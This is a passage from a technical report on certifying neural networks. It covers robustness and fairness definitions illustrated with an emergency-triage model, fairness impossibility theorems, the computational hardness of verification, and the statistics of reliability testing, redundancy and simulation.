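A good classifier should be unsure near its boundary, so considering only inputs with confidence above κ excludes the unavoidable counterexamples. For the triage model, the permitted errors can move the score by at most 1.5, and a score of 1.5 corresponds to a confidence of 0.82. The model is therefore globally robust in this sense for any κ of 0.82 or more. The guarantee covers all future patients whose readings give a confidence above κ, but no others.

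Even this can be too strict. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) found in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* that networks that seem intuitively secure can fail it, and proposed a symmetric version that counts a disagreement only if the model is confident about both inputs. In their example, a network calls a picture a dog with 95% confidence and, after a few pixels change, a cat with 60%. If the software rejects every answer below 80% confidence, nobody acts on the "cat". The triage model satisfies the symmetric version for any κ of 0.68 or more.

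Suppose κ is 0.7 and a 50-year-old woman has a true heart rate of 120 and 94% oxygen. From these values, the model would classify her as urgent with a confidence of 0.73. The monitor instead reads 115 and 96%, and the model answers "can wait" with a confidence of 0.62. The 2024 definition treats this pair as a counterexample, but the symmetric one does not. A proof of the symmetric version is therefore valid even if the software prints "can wait", and it protects her only if the software withholds that answer and sends her to a nurse.

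A developer can also change the model's confidence without changing its decisions. If every score is halved, no score crosses zero, so every decision stays the same. But the largest possible effect of the errors falls from 1.5 to 0.75, and the model now passes the 2024 definition at a κ of 0.7, which it failed before. It passes because the guarantee now covers fewer people. The woman with the heart rate of 120, for example, gets a confidence of 0.62 and is no longer covered. In the extreme, the guarantee covers nobody. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) describes a search for the lowest κ at which some small networks, trained on census data, were globally robust. For the larger tolerances, no valid input could produce the confidence that the search returned. A certificate should therefore state what share of real patients has confidence above κ.

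The model can also have a third answer, such as "unsure", for inputs where its top two scores are close. Alternatively, the requirement can apply to scores instead of answers. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form, in which inputs within ε of each other must give outputs within a second tolerance, δ. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) uses a version of this. The triage model satisfies the requirement for δ = 1.5 even at its boundary, because its score changes gradually. But hospitals act on the answer, which can still change if the score crosses zero while moving by a permitted amount.

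### Individual fairness

Individual fairness has almost the same form. Split each input into the protected attributes a and the remaining attributes v. The requirement is then:

for all (a, v), (a′, v′): if a ≠ a′ and |vᵢ − v′ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every i, then class(f(a, v)) = class(f(a′, v′))

Two people who are alike in everything except a protected attribute must get the same decision. When every ε is zero, this rule covers only people who match exactly on everything else. The triage model fails this test for sex. A 50-year-old woman with a heart rate of 108 and 94% oxygen has a score of −0.2 and can wait, while a man of the same age with the same readings has a score of 0.2 and is urgent.

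When ε is above zero, the boundary problem returns, because two people on either side of the boundary can differ slightly in heart rate as well as in sex. Athavale and colleagues therefore add the condition conf(f(x)) > κ here too. The condition is harder to defend for fairness. Being male adds 0.4 to the score, and a score of 0.4 corresponds to a confidence of 0.60, so for exactly matched patients the triage model is provably fair at any κ of 0.60 or more. Yet it still favours every man over an otherwise identical woman. This advantage can change only close decisions, which κ excludes. Zhao and colleagues defend the threshold by arguing that organisations often leave low-confidence outputs out of their decisions. If a hospital uses those outputs, the proof does not exclude the unfair treatment it was meant to rule out.

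Small differences in notation can matter as much as κ. When there are several protected attributes, Athavale and colleagues' printed formula compares two people only if all of the attributes differ, while Zhao and colleagues' compares them if at least one differs. For example, a model might classify men under 65 and women over 65 as urgent and everyone else as able to wait. If sex and age group both have to differ, a young man is compared only with an old woman, and both are urgent, so the model passes. It fails under Zhao and colleagues' formula because it treats men and women of the same age group in opposite ways. The fairness experiments in the 2024 paper each used one protected attribute, for which the two formulas agree.

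A yes-or-no verdict also doesn't show how common unfair decisions are. Zhao and colleagues instead measure the share of confidently classified inputs for which no permitted change alters the decision. This is more informative, but it covers possible inputs rather than actual patients, so a combination of readings that doctors see once in a decade can count as much as one they see every hour.

A model that calls every patient urgent satisfies all these definitions perfectly. Robustness and fairness requirements therefore need an accuracy requirement beside them.

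### Properties that compare two runs

An ordinary safety requirement might be that the model never tells a patient with 75% oxygen saturation to wait, and one patient is enough to show a violation. One input is also enough to show a violation of local robustness, because the verifier can compute the model's answer for the chosen patient beforehand and then search for a nearby input with a different answer.

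A violation of global robustness or individual fairness always involves two decisions. Sending a woman with a heart rate of 108 to the waiting room may be reasonable, and so may seeing a man with the same readings at once, but together the two decisions show that sex made the difference. Computer scientists call such requirements "2-safety" properties because a counterexample consists of two runs of the same program. To check one, a verifier can join two copies of the network and search over both inputs together, as Athavale and colleagues do.

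Until recently, VNN-LIB, the standard language for stating requirements to verifiers, had no direct way to express a requirement that refers to several runs of one network. Version 1.0 assumed one network with one input and one output. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) explains that people worked around this by merging copies of the network into a single file, so they verified a different file from the one they would deploy. Version 2.0 lets them state such requirements directly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 24 benchmarks in the competition's main track are now available in both versions. None of the competition's 30 benchmarks concerns fairness between people.

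Two-run properties can also express medical knowledge more directly than robustness does. For example, if a patient's oxygen falls and nothing else changes, the network must never rate the patient as less urgent. The competition already includes similar monotonicity requirements for networks that estimate how long aircraft parts will last. A doctor would recognise any counterexample to this requirement as a mistake, whereas a counterexample to global robustness may only show where the decision boundary lies.

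Gupta and colleagues instead check only the decisions that a model has actually made. Their monitor raises an alarm when the model treats a new input differently from a similar earlier one. Two nearly identical patients on either side of the boundary trigger an alarm only if both turn up, but in a busy emergency department, patients close to the boundary will turn up often. The monitor proves nothing about future patients, and it finds a violation only after the model has decided about both people.

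### Group fairness

Group measures compare statistics over many people. Let D = 1 if the model flags a patient as urgent, Y = 1 if the patient needs urgent care, and R be the model's reported probability of need. Suppose a department sees 1,000 women, of whom 100 need urgent care, and 1,000 men, of whom 200 do. In both groups, the model flags 80% of the patients who need urgent care and 10% of those who don't.

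| Measure | What must be equal for women and men | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal selection | P(D = 1), the share called urgent | 17% | 24% |
| Equal error rates | P(D = 0, given Y = 1), the share of needy patients missed | 20% | 20% |
| | P(D = 1, given Y = 0), the false alarm rate | 10% | 10% |
| Equal predictive value | P(Y = 1, given D = 1), the share of urgent calls that are right | 47% | 67% |
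| Calibration | P(Y = 1, given R = r) = r for every r; here r = 60% | 45% | 60% |

The calibration figures are an added assumption because they depend on the reported probabilities as well as the decisions. In this example, the model satisfies equal error rates but fails the other measures. When groups differ in how often they are ill, theorems rule out satisfying all these measures at once, so somebody has to choose which ones to require.

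In triage, equal selection is the hardest to justify. Men in this example need urgent care twice as often, so equalising the shares would mean flagging more healthy women as urgent or missing more ill men. Equal error rates ensure that an ill woman and an ill man are equally likely to be missed. Predictive value also matters, because if more than half of the urgent calls for women are wrong, nurses may start to take those calls less seriously, and equal error rates would then no longer mean equal care.

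A verifier can settle individual fairness from the weights alone, but the group measures also depend on the patient population, so the same weights can pass at one hospital and fail at another. A theorem about group fairness therefore needs an assumption about that population, and checking the assumption takes data. Group fairness is easier to monitor than individual fairness, however. Gupta and colleagues point out that a monitor of group fairness can keep a few running totals, while a monitor of individual fairness has to keep every past decision.

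### Decisions that the formulas leave to people

When the tolerance ε stands for measurement error, it can be based on the instrument's accuracy. If the oximeter is accurate to within 2 points, 2 points is a sensible value. Developers usually rescale inputs before feeding them to a network, so doctors can judge this value only if the requirement is in clinical units. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of dosing the antibiotic vancomycin, shows how to state requirements in terms of the original clinical values and translate them automatically for the verifier.

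A developer who chooses ε can choose a value that the model will pass. In the competition's benchmark on power grids, the proposers adjusted perturbation sizes according to whether a simple attack could easily find a counterexample. That is reasonable for comparing verifiers, since it produces hard problems, but in certification it would mean fitting the requirement to the product. Someone other than the developer should therefore set ε before the verifier runs.

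The choice of κ depends partly on staffing. A higher κ makes the proof easier but leaves more patients below the threshold, and nurses have to assess them without the model's help. A hospital with few nurses at night might prefer a lower κ, but its model may not satisfy the property at that threshold.

Someone also has to decide which inputs can occur. Liu, an engineer at Collins Aerospace, argues in *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace* that counterexamples outside the operational design domain are irrelevant to certification. Engineers usually define that domain with a separate range for each input, although many inputs are related. If a triage model took both blood pressure readings, separate ranges would include patients whose lower reading exceeds their upper one, which is impossible. Liu proposes using the convex hull instead, the smallest region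 without dents or holes that contains all the training examples. This would exclude the impossible readings, but also real patients more extreme than any in the training data, who may most need a reliable answer.

Pulse oximeters tend to overestimate oxygen levels in people with darker skin, so a Black patient and a White patient who both have a reading of 94% may not be equally ill. Individual fairness with ε = 0 still requires the model to treat them alike, so a model would satisfy the requirement by ignoring the device's error and violate it by correcting for the error.

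A patient's age and sex should sometimes affect a model's decision. A heart rate of 130 is normal in a newborn but worrying in an adult at rest, so a triage model for all ages that ignored age would be dangerous. Healthy women tend to have less troponin in their blood than healthy men. Troponin is a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, and some heart attack tests use a lower threshold for women because of this difference. Requiring proof that sex never affects the result would rule out such tests. A narrower requirement may be better, for example that among adults, greater age may raise a patient's urgency but never lower it. A verifier can check this as easily as a blanket ban on using age or sex, but someone first has to decide, on both medical and moral grounds, that it is right.

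Proxies allow a model to discriminate without using the protected attribute. Suppose the developer of the triage model deletes the 0.4 for men and adds points for height. The model now satisfies individual fairness for sex when ε is zero, since sex is no longer an input, but men still get higher scores on average because they are taller. The formula doesn't detect this because it holds height fixed while sex changes. A tolerance of 15 cm for height would expose the problem, but it would also restrict legitimate uses of height, such as judging whether a patient's lung capacity is normal. Another option is to change sex along with every attribute it influences. That requires a causal model of how sex affects the body and access to care, and experts may disagree about the model.

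An X-ray has no field for sex or race that a verifier could change, although neural networks can often infer both from the image. To state individual fairness, someone would have to define what the same patient's X-ray would look like if the patient were of the other sex. A generative model could draw one, but the proof would then be about the difference as that model draws it. Gupta and colleagues describe a related, general approach that counts two images as similar if a second AI model places them close together. The certificate then also depends on the second model, and a verifier that takes that model as given does not test whether its measure of similarity is right. Group measures are more practical for X-rays if the hospital has recorded each patient's group.

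Group measures rely on Y, the record of who needed urgent care, which may be wrong. In the example above, suppose that past staff failed to recognise 25 more women who needed urgent care, and that the model, trained on their decisions, calls none of these women urgent. The model would still appear to find 80% of the patients who needed urgent care in both groups, but it would actually find only 80 of 125 women, or 64%. More data from the same hospital would make the estimate more precise without correcting it. The algorithm that used past spending to estimate illness had this kind of fault, and no formula that takes the recorded labels as true can detect it.

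### Realistic changes to images

For images, the usual distance between pixel values has little to do with how scenes change. If a camera turns slightly and the picture shifts sideways by one pixel, some pixels along the edge of a white road marking go from nearly black to nearly white. A person would hardly notice, but by the usual measure the two pictures are almost as far apart as possible. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel et al., 2026) explains that a larger radius doesn't solve this, because it would include the shifted picture along with a vast number of images that no camera movement could produce. Some of them might not show a road at all, so a classifier should not give all of them the same answer.

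The requirements researchers set for verifiers in 2026 are mostly modest. In one of the competition's image benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe, each pixel may change by 1/255 of its range, a single step of brightness in an ordinary image file. Another covers camera movements of only about a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. A third, on "real-world distribution shifts", uses handwritten digits that a generative model has slanted. These are fair tests of the tools, but passing them is weak evidence that a network would be robust when it uses a camera on a moving car.

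Durand and colleagues, who work at the air taxi maker Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence, specify larger camera movements directly. For a flat surface such as a road sign, geometry determines which point of the original picture ends up at each pixel when the camera moves. Each pixel's value is therefore a function of, for example, the camera's angle. Their program uses a limit on how fast that function can change to enclose it between straight lines, and a verifier then checks every image between the lines. They tested this on a network that shows pilots whether a runway is visible. The network was provably robust on 16% of test images when the camera moved by up to 10 cm and on 1% when it turned by up to 1 degree. It had not been trained for robustness, and networks that have been may do better. The method assumes a flat scene in which nothing blocks the view, and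 it doesn't cover snow or lens flare.

The standard physical model of fog is simple. A pixel keeps a fraction t = e^−βd of its original value and takes the remaining 1 − t from the colour of the fog, where β is the density of the fog and d is the distance to the object. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which 2% of the contrast remains. If visibility is 100 metres, a pedestrian 10 metres away keeps 68% of the contrast and one 50 metres away keeps only 14%. Someone who knew the distance behind every pixel, which an ordinary photograph doesn't record, could write "fog down to 100 metres' visibility" as a range for the single number β, and a verifier could in principle search that range.

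Most work on realistic weather tests models without proving anything about them, but it shows what a good specification would need, such as physical units. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (2026), a test tool for camera-based navigation systems, expresses fog in metres of visibility and rain in millimetres per hour, accounts for distance, and can combine several conditions. *Lost in Fog* (2026) relates its fog settings to visibilities of about 500 and 100 metres, and scales brightness to imitate glare and tunnel entrances. Without such units, a claim of robustness to fog can be misleading. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) points out that "fog" in popular benchmarks is an image-processing effect, while driving simulators derive it from distance and light, and severity means something different in each.

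Combinations of disturbances make the problem harder. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a simulation in which a car's perception system failed in clear weather when it faced an altered stop sign and severe sun glare at once. Small changes in the sun's height had large effects. Separate proofs for glare and for altered signs would not have covered the two together.

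Where no simple equation exists, researchers can use another network to produce the changes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses a generative model to specify changes such as fog and brightness. The verifier joins the generator to the classifier and checks every image the generator can produce within a chosen range of settings. *veriFIRE* (2026), a case study of a wildfire detector, instead starts from the sensor manufacturer's formula for blur, which has four parameters for position, spread and intensity. The verifier can't handle this formula directly, so a small network approximates it. According to the study, the error this introduces is negligible compared with the sensor's noise. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) covers ranges of motion blur and brightness for networks that steer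 cars.

A proof of this kind covers only images the generator can produce. If the generator was trained on pictures of light mist, the classifier may pass verification and still fail in dense fog. Using a manufacturer's formula in the generator reduces this risk, since an engineer can compare the formula with the real sensor.

A new hospital scanner would be harder to specify, because its noise, sharpness and contrast depend on hardware and image-processing software that may not exist yet when the verifier runs. Once the scanner is known, its manufacturer could supply a description like the one for the wildfire sensor, and the developer could repeat the proof.

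A limit on changes to an image cannot cover a change in the patient population, because the population can change without any image changing. In the mammography simulation, only the mix of women changed. A requirement that covers this must apply to the population, as the group measures do, and someone has to check it again when the population changes.

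## Mathematical limits on fairness criteria, proof and testing

Once a requirement is stated exactly, mathematics can help show whether any system could meet it, how long a proof might take, and how much testing could replace the proof. The best-known results are discouraging, and critics of certification often cite them. These results are correct, but they rest on assumptions, some of which a certification scheme can avoid.

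### Fairness measures that exclude one another

In the earlier emergency department example, 100 of 1,000 women and 200 of 1,000 men need urgent care. The model had equal error rates for both sexes, but its urgent calls were right less often for women. The developer could retune it so that half of its urgent calls are right for each sex, while it still misses 20% of the patients in need. It would then find 80 of the women in need and raise 80 false alarms among the 900 women who can wait, a false alarm rate of 8.9%. For men, it would find 160 in need and raise 160 false alarms among the 800 who can wait, a rate of 20%.

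The same reasoning works for any numbers. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group that needs urgent care. Let FNR (the false negative rate) be the share of those patients the model misses, FPR (the false positive rate) the false alarm rate, and PPV (the positive predictive value) the share of urgent calls that are right. In a group of N people there are Np(1 − FNR) correct alarms and N(1 − p)FPR false ones. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of false alarms to correct ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Solving for the false alarm rate gives

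FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows that if two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) but different base rates, their false alarm rates must differ, unless the model raises no false alarms. The developer can only choose which of the three measures will differ between the groups. To lower the men's false alarm rate to 8.9% while keeping half of its urgent calls correct, the model would have to miss 64% of the men in need.

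Chouldechova was responding to a dispute over COMPAS, a score that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica journalists had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to be rated high risk. The company behind COMPAS replied, also correctly, that its high-risk ratings were right equally often for both groups. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. With equal PPV and equal FNR, this difference alone would make the false alarm rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual gap was wider, partly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of White ones.

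Many models report a probability instead of a yes or no, and a similar conflict arises there. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions. The scores should be calibrated within each group, the people in need should have the same average score in both groups, and so should the people not in need. Call these two averages y and x. Because calibrated scores match how often patients are in need, the average score in a group equals its base rate:

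p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, and therefore x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

For the women in the example, x must equal (1 − y)/9, and for the men (1 − y)/4. Both can hold only if y is 1 and x is 0, which means the model is certain and correct about every patient. The only other way to avoid the conflict is for the two groups to have the same base rate. The argument does not depend on how the scores are produced, so the conflict would remain if nurses estimated the probabilities instead of the model.

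A regulator could accept near equality, but Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that even approximately meeting all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The equation shows how close to perfect the prediction must be. If the model is calibrated and y is the same for both sexes, the gap in x is (1/4 − 1/9) × (1 − y). When patients in need get an average score of 0.5, the gap is 7 percentage points, and shrinking it to 1 point requires an average score of 0.93. Near equality is much easier to achieve for rare conditions. With base rates of 2% and 3%, the gap can never exceed about 1 point, so a hospital might reasonably ignore it for a disease such as sepsis. The average score of patients not in need would still be 1.5 times as high in one group as in the other, so the regulator has to decide whether to limit the difference or the ratio.

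When the gap is too large to ignore, someone has to choose a measure, and they can base the choice on the harm at stake. Chouldechova analyses a simple policy in which people rated high risk get a longer penalty. Among people who would not have reoffended, the difference between groups in average penalty equals the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false alarm rates. The same arithmetic applies to triage. If a false alarm puts a patient through two hours of needless tests, the retuned model causes an average of 24 minutes of needless tests for each man who can wait and 11 minutes for each woman who can wait. That is unfair, but a missed emergency can kill, and the model misses emergencies equally often in both groups. A hospital therefore has good reason to insist on equal miss rates and tolerate some difference in false alarm rates, while a court that jails people based on a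 score has good reason to care more about false alarms.

The theorems rule out certifying that an imperfect model satisfies every group fairness measure at once when base rates differ between groups. A certificate could still guarantee equal miss rates, or both equal miss rates and equal predictive value if the model is accurate enough. The theorems do not apply to individual fairness, which doesn't involve base rates. Because of these limits, a certificate that calls a system "fair" is meaningless unless it names the measure.

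### The difficulty of exact proof

A verifier has to decide whether a region of inputs contains a counterexample. Katz and colleagues argued in their paper on Reluplex that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which anyone can quickly check a "yes", given the right evidence. Here the evidence is the counterexample, which an engineer can check by running the network on it. An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

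The proof translates a problem already known to be hard, called 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. Let the inputs a, b and c be 1 for true and 0 for false. One ReLU can then represent the clause:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

If any of the three parts is true, the sum a + b + (1 − c) is at least 1, the ReLU outputs zero and y is 1. The sum is zero only when A and B are false and C is true, and then y is zero. Without the ReLU, a clause with three true parts would count three times and could make up for a clause with none. The network adds up the outputs of all its clauses, and the total can equal the number of clauses if and only if the formula has a solution. A verifier that could quickly determine whether any such network can reach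 that total could therefore also quickly solve every 3-SAT problem.

There is a catch, because a network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1. If every input is 0.5, every clause outputs 1, even when the formula has no solution. Katz and colleagues added extra ReLUs to force each input close to 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that these let 0.5 through as well. Their own version computes

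ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

for each input x and requires the result to be zero, which happens only at 0 and 1. With this repair, and another to the part of the proof that places the problem in NP, the theorem stands. It holds even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

Sälzer and Lange's proof also shows that ReLUs make verification hard. Each ReLU is either active, passing its input on unchanged, or inactive, giving zero. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network becomes a set of linear equations, and linear programming settles the question quickly. But n ReLUs have 2ⁿ possible combinations of states. A model without ReLUs is easy to check, as *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) confirms for networks that only multiply and add. A verifier could therefore have settled many questions about Epic's first sepsis model, which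 had no ReLUs, in moments, but the proofs would not have helped the model catch more cases.

The collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues checked have 300 ReLUs each, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of active and inactive states. Most of these cannot occur or do not matter. Within a limited region of inputs, many ReLUs are always active or always inactive, so the verifier, Reluplex, has to consider both states only for the rest. To prove one property of 41 networks, Reluplex split the problem into cases about 1.5 million times, an average of 37,000 per network, and took 110 hours of computing. Reluplex ran out of time on four more networks, and also on the claim that one network never advises a strong turn when the other aircraft is far above or below.

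The size of the region greatly affects how long a proof takes. For one input to one of these networks, Reluplex proved local robustness in 6 seconds with a radius of 0.01, 22 minutes with a radius of 0.05, and 4 hours with a radius of 0.1. A wider radius leaves more ReLUs undecided, so certifying robustness to realistic disturbances tends to take longer than certifying it to tiny ones.

Since practice can be so much better than the worst case, researchers have looked for a feature of real networks that would guarantee quick proofs. Recent theorems rule out several candidates, including a small number of inputs, such as the triage model's four. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions within which it is linear, and a verifier can check them one at a time. With d inputs, ℓ − 1 hidden layers and at most n neurons in each, the number of regions can grow like n^((ℓ−1)d). Four inputs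 and two hidden layers of 100 neurons allow roughly 10¹⁶ regions. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, proved that no general method can do substantially better than this enumeration, assuming that 3-SAT takes exponential time. Narrow layers do not guarantee quick proofs either, according to *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026).

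*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that exact verification probably remains hard when a little random noise is added to every weight. This counters the hope that hard cases need artificially precise weights, as in the 3-SAT construction, and that real training is too messy to produce them. The proof uses formulas in which either all clauses can be true at once or at least a tenth must fail. The difference between the two cases grows with the number of clauses, so the noise almost never hides it. An exact verifier that was fast on average for every network with such noise would therefore give a fast randomised method for all problems in NP, which experts consider very unlikely.

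These results concern the worst network someone could construct. Soltanalian says explicitly that his theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify. An authority needs a proof about the one network it is assessing, not a verifier that works for every network, and the developer can choose and even train that network to make the proof easier.

A sound verifier that runs out of time returns "unknown", and the authority can refuse the certificate. NP-completeness can therefore keep a good system out of use, but it cannot cause a bad one to pass. The same applies to verifiers that save time by estimating the range of a network's outputs instead of calculating it exactly. Froese and colleagues proved that even approximating a network's greatest output within any constant factor is NP-hard, so quick estimates must sometimes be too loose to prove a property that is true.

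For these reasons the theorem is a weaker objection than some critics suggest. Levy and Perl cite it to support their limit of a few thousand neurons, but the theorem contains no such number. It describes how the time can grow in the worst case. Only experiments can show the practical limit for a given kind of network and requirement.

The theorem does, however, make counterexamples easier for an authority to check than proofs that none exist. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but nobody knows how to write every such proof in a form short enough to check quickly. A proof about inputs also assumes that the stored weights don't change. Questions about changes to the weights, which matter if a hardware fault or an attacker could alter them, are probably harder still, according to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*.

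### The arithmetic of reliability testing

Testing avoids this difficulty because it doesn't depend on how the network works inside. Its limit comes from the rarity of the failures. Suppose a system fails with probability r in each hour of operation, independently of other hours. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. To get an upper bound with 95% confidence, find the failure rate at which so long a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

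e^(−rn) = 0.05, and therefore r = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a system runs for 3,000 hours without a failure, an engineer can claim with 95% confidence that it fails less than once per 1,000 hours. Showing with the same confidence that a system meets aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, one in a billion hours, would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A single failure during the test raises the upper bound on the hourly failure rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of hours tested.

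Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, made a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) for a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Waiting for one failure would take over a million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Less extreme requirements can be tested. To show that a system makes a certain dangerous mistake in fewer than one case in 10,000, a hospital would need 30,000 cases without that mistake.

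The calculation optimistically assumes that the test cases resemble those in real use, that someone notices every failure, and that the system never changes. In practice, developers fix the faults they find, and statistical models can estimate how reliability improves as a result. Butler and Finelli applied one such model to a small program whose failure probability had fallen to 0.0008 per input after the removal of six bugs. By extrapolation, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why progress slows. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that remain rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000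 years of operation. The assumption that the system never changes is especially problematic for a neural network, because retraining can alter its behaviour across all inputs at once, and earlier testing may then provide little evidence about the new version.

Engineers usually know something about a system before testing it, and Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics to combine such prior beliefs with test results. For an observer who starts from a particular form of complete ignorance, the chance that the system runs another t hours without failure after t₀ failure-free hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). A thousand failure-free hours therefore give only even odds of another thousand. To get even odds of a million failure-free hours from a thousand-hour test, the observer would essentially have to believe before the test that the system was that reliable.

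A strong belief of that kind would need its own evidence. A company's record could provide some, but it is usually short. If all ten earlier projects met their targets, and nothing else is known, the estimated chance that the next one does is 11/12. The remaining 1 in 12 chance that it falls short is far too high when the target is one failure in a billion hours. Combining a good record with a long failure-free test helps, but closes only a small part of the gap.

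### Redundancy, simulation and fleets

Redundancy works well for hardware. Suppose three separately written programs vote on every decision, and each is wrong once in a million runs. If their failures are independent, the probability that at least two are wrong on the same run is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or three in a trillion. At one run per second, that is about one failure in 100 million hours, a figure calculated entirely from error rates that testers can measure.

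The weak point is the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than independent versions would have. One reason is that some inputs are harder to handle correctly, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Similarly, two networks trained on the same photographs may well fail to detect the same unusual pedestrian.

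Testing cannot establish independence at the level required. Butler and Finelli imagine software versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours but fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and an engineer who assumed independence would then overstate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 300. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report clear evidence in *Modelling software design diversity* that multiple versions bring some improvement over one. However, that improvement can't be calculated by multiplying the separate failure rates.

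A more cautious design relies less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite draft guidance for British nuclear plants, under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest. Showing a rate of one failure in 10,000 takes 30,000 demands without a failure, which is feasible. For AI, this suggests putting a simple conventional safeguard around the network and certifying the combination, although someone still has to show that the safeguard works when the network fails.

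Simulation can accumulate test hours much faster than real driving. Running 10,000 simulators at 100 times normal speed would produce three billion hours in about four months. Computers in 1993 could not do this, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that fast, cheap machines have changed that part of the problem. But they point out that other doubts then dominate, such as whether the software that runs the tests and judges the answers is itself trustworthy. In a driving simulator, the position of each pedestrian is known, so judging the network's answer is easier than on a real road. It is harder to know whether the simulated pedestrians look and behave enough like real ones. Running the simulator for longer also will not reveal a hazard that it leaves out.

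Fleets accumulate many hours of real operation. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that at a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of suffering such a failure in 30 years. That corresponds to roughly 100 million flight hours, only a thirtieth of what the test requires. Even if the whole fleet retired without a catastrophic failure, the data would support a bound of three failures per 100 million hours.

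Robotaxis are easier to test because they are compared with human drivers. American roads see about one death per 80 million miles, so 240 million miles without a death would show with 95% confidence that a fleet has a lower death rate. If each of Waymo's 4,488 vehicles covered 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would drive that far in about 13 months. But the public would bear the risk during the test, and strictly speaking, the count would restart with every important software update. In both aviation and driving, a fleet's reliability can be confirmed only after the authority has let it operate.

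Littlewood and Strigini object to the idea, which others have attributed to them, that testing cannot support reliability claims beyond some fixed figure, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available. The arithmetic does rule out claiming extreme reliability from a feasible amount of ordinary testing alone. Sampling tools that report much smaller failure probabilities from modest numbers of trials have to add an assumption. Levy and Perl's tool, for example, assumes that certain confidence scores follow a normal distribution, at least after a mathematical transformation.

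A formal proof can supply some of the missing evidence by reducing the situations that testers must cover. Suppose engineers could prove that a collision-avoidance system behaves safely except in conditions that make up one of every 1,000 flight hours. The system could then fail once per million hours in those conditions and still meet the overall limit of one failure per billion hours. Showing this would take three million failure-free hours of testing instead of three billion, which a good simulator could realistically run.

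A proof can replace some testing only if it is correct and its specification matches the real aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that engineers cannot allow for a mismatch by adding a safety margin, as they would with a steel beam. In 2011 they noted that formal methods had improved but that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. Without such data, a certification authority has little basis for deciding how many hours of testing a proof should replace.

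## Benchmark experiments on proving robustness

The best verifiers can now handle networks with more than a million neurons when checking robustness to small input changes, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025). These verifiers estimate a network's outputs quickly and search case by case only where the estimates are too loose to give a proof. Levy and Perl put the practical limit at a few thousand neurons, and the complexity results do not settle the question.

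### Bounds and case splits

To prove that a classifier is locally robust at a picture of a pedestrian, a verifier has to show that "pedestrian" keeps the highest score under every permitted change to the picture. It can do this by showing that the "pedestrian" score minus each other score always stays above zero. Most of the work is therefore finding limits on a network's outputs when its inputs vary within a range.

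Interval bound propagation is the cheapest way to find such limits. The verifier takes the lowest and highest value of each input, works out the lowest and highest value that each neuron in the first layer could have, and continues layer by layer. Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two ReLUs:

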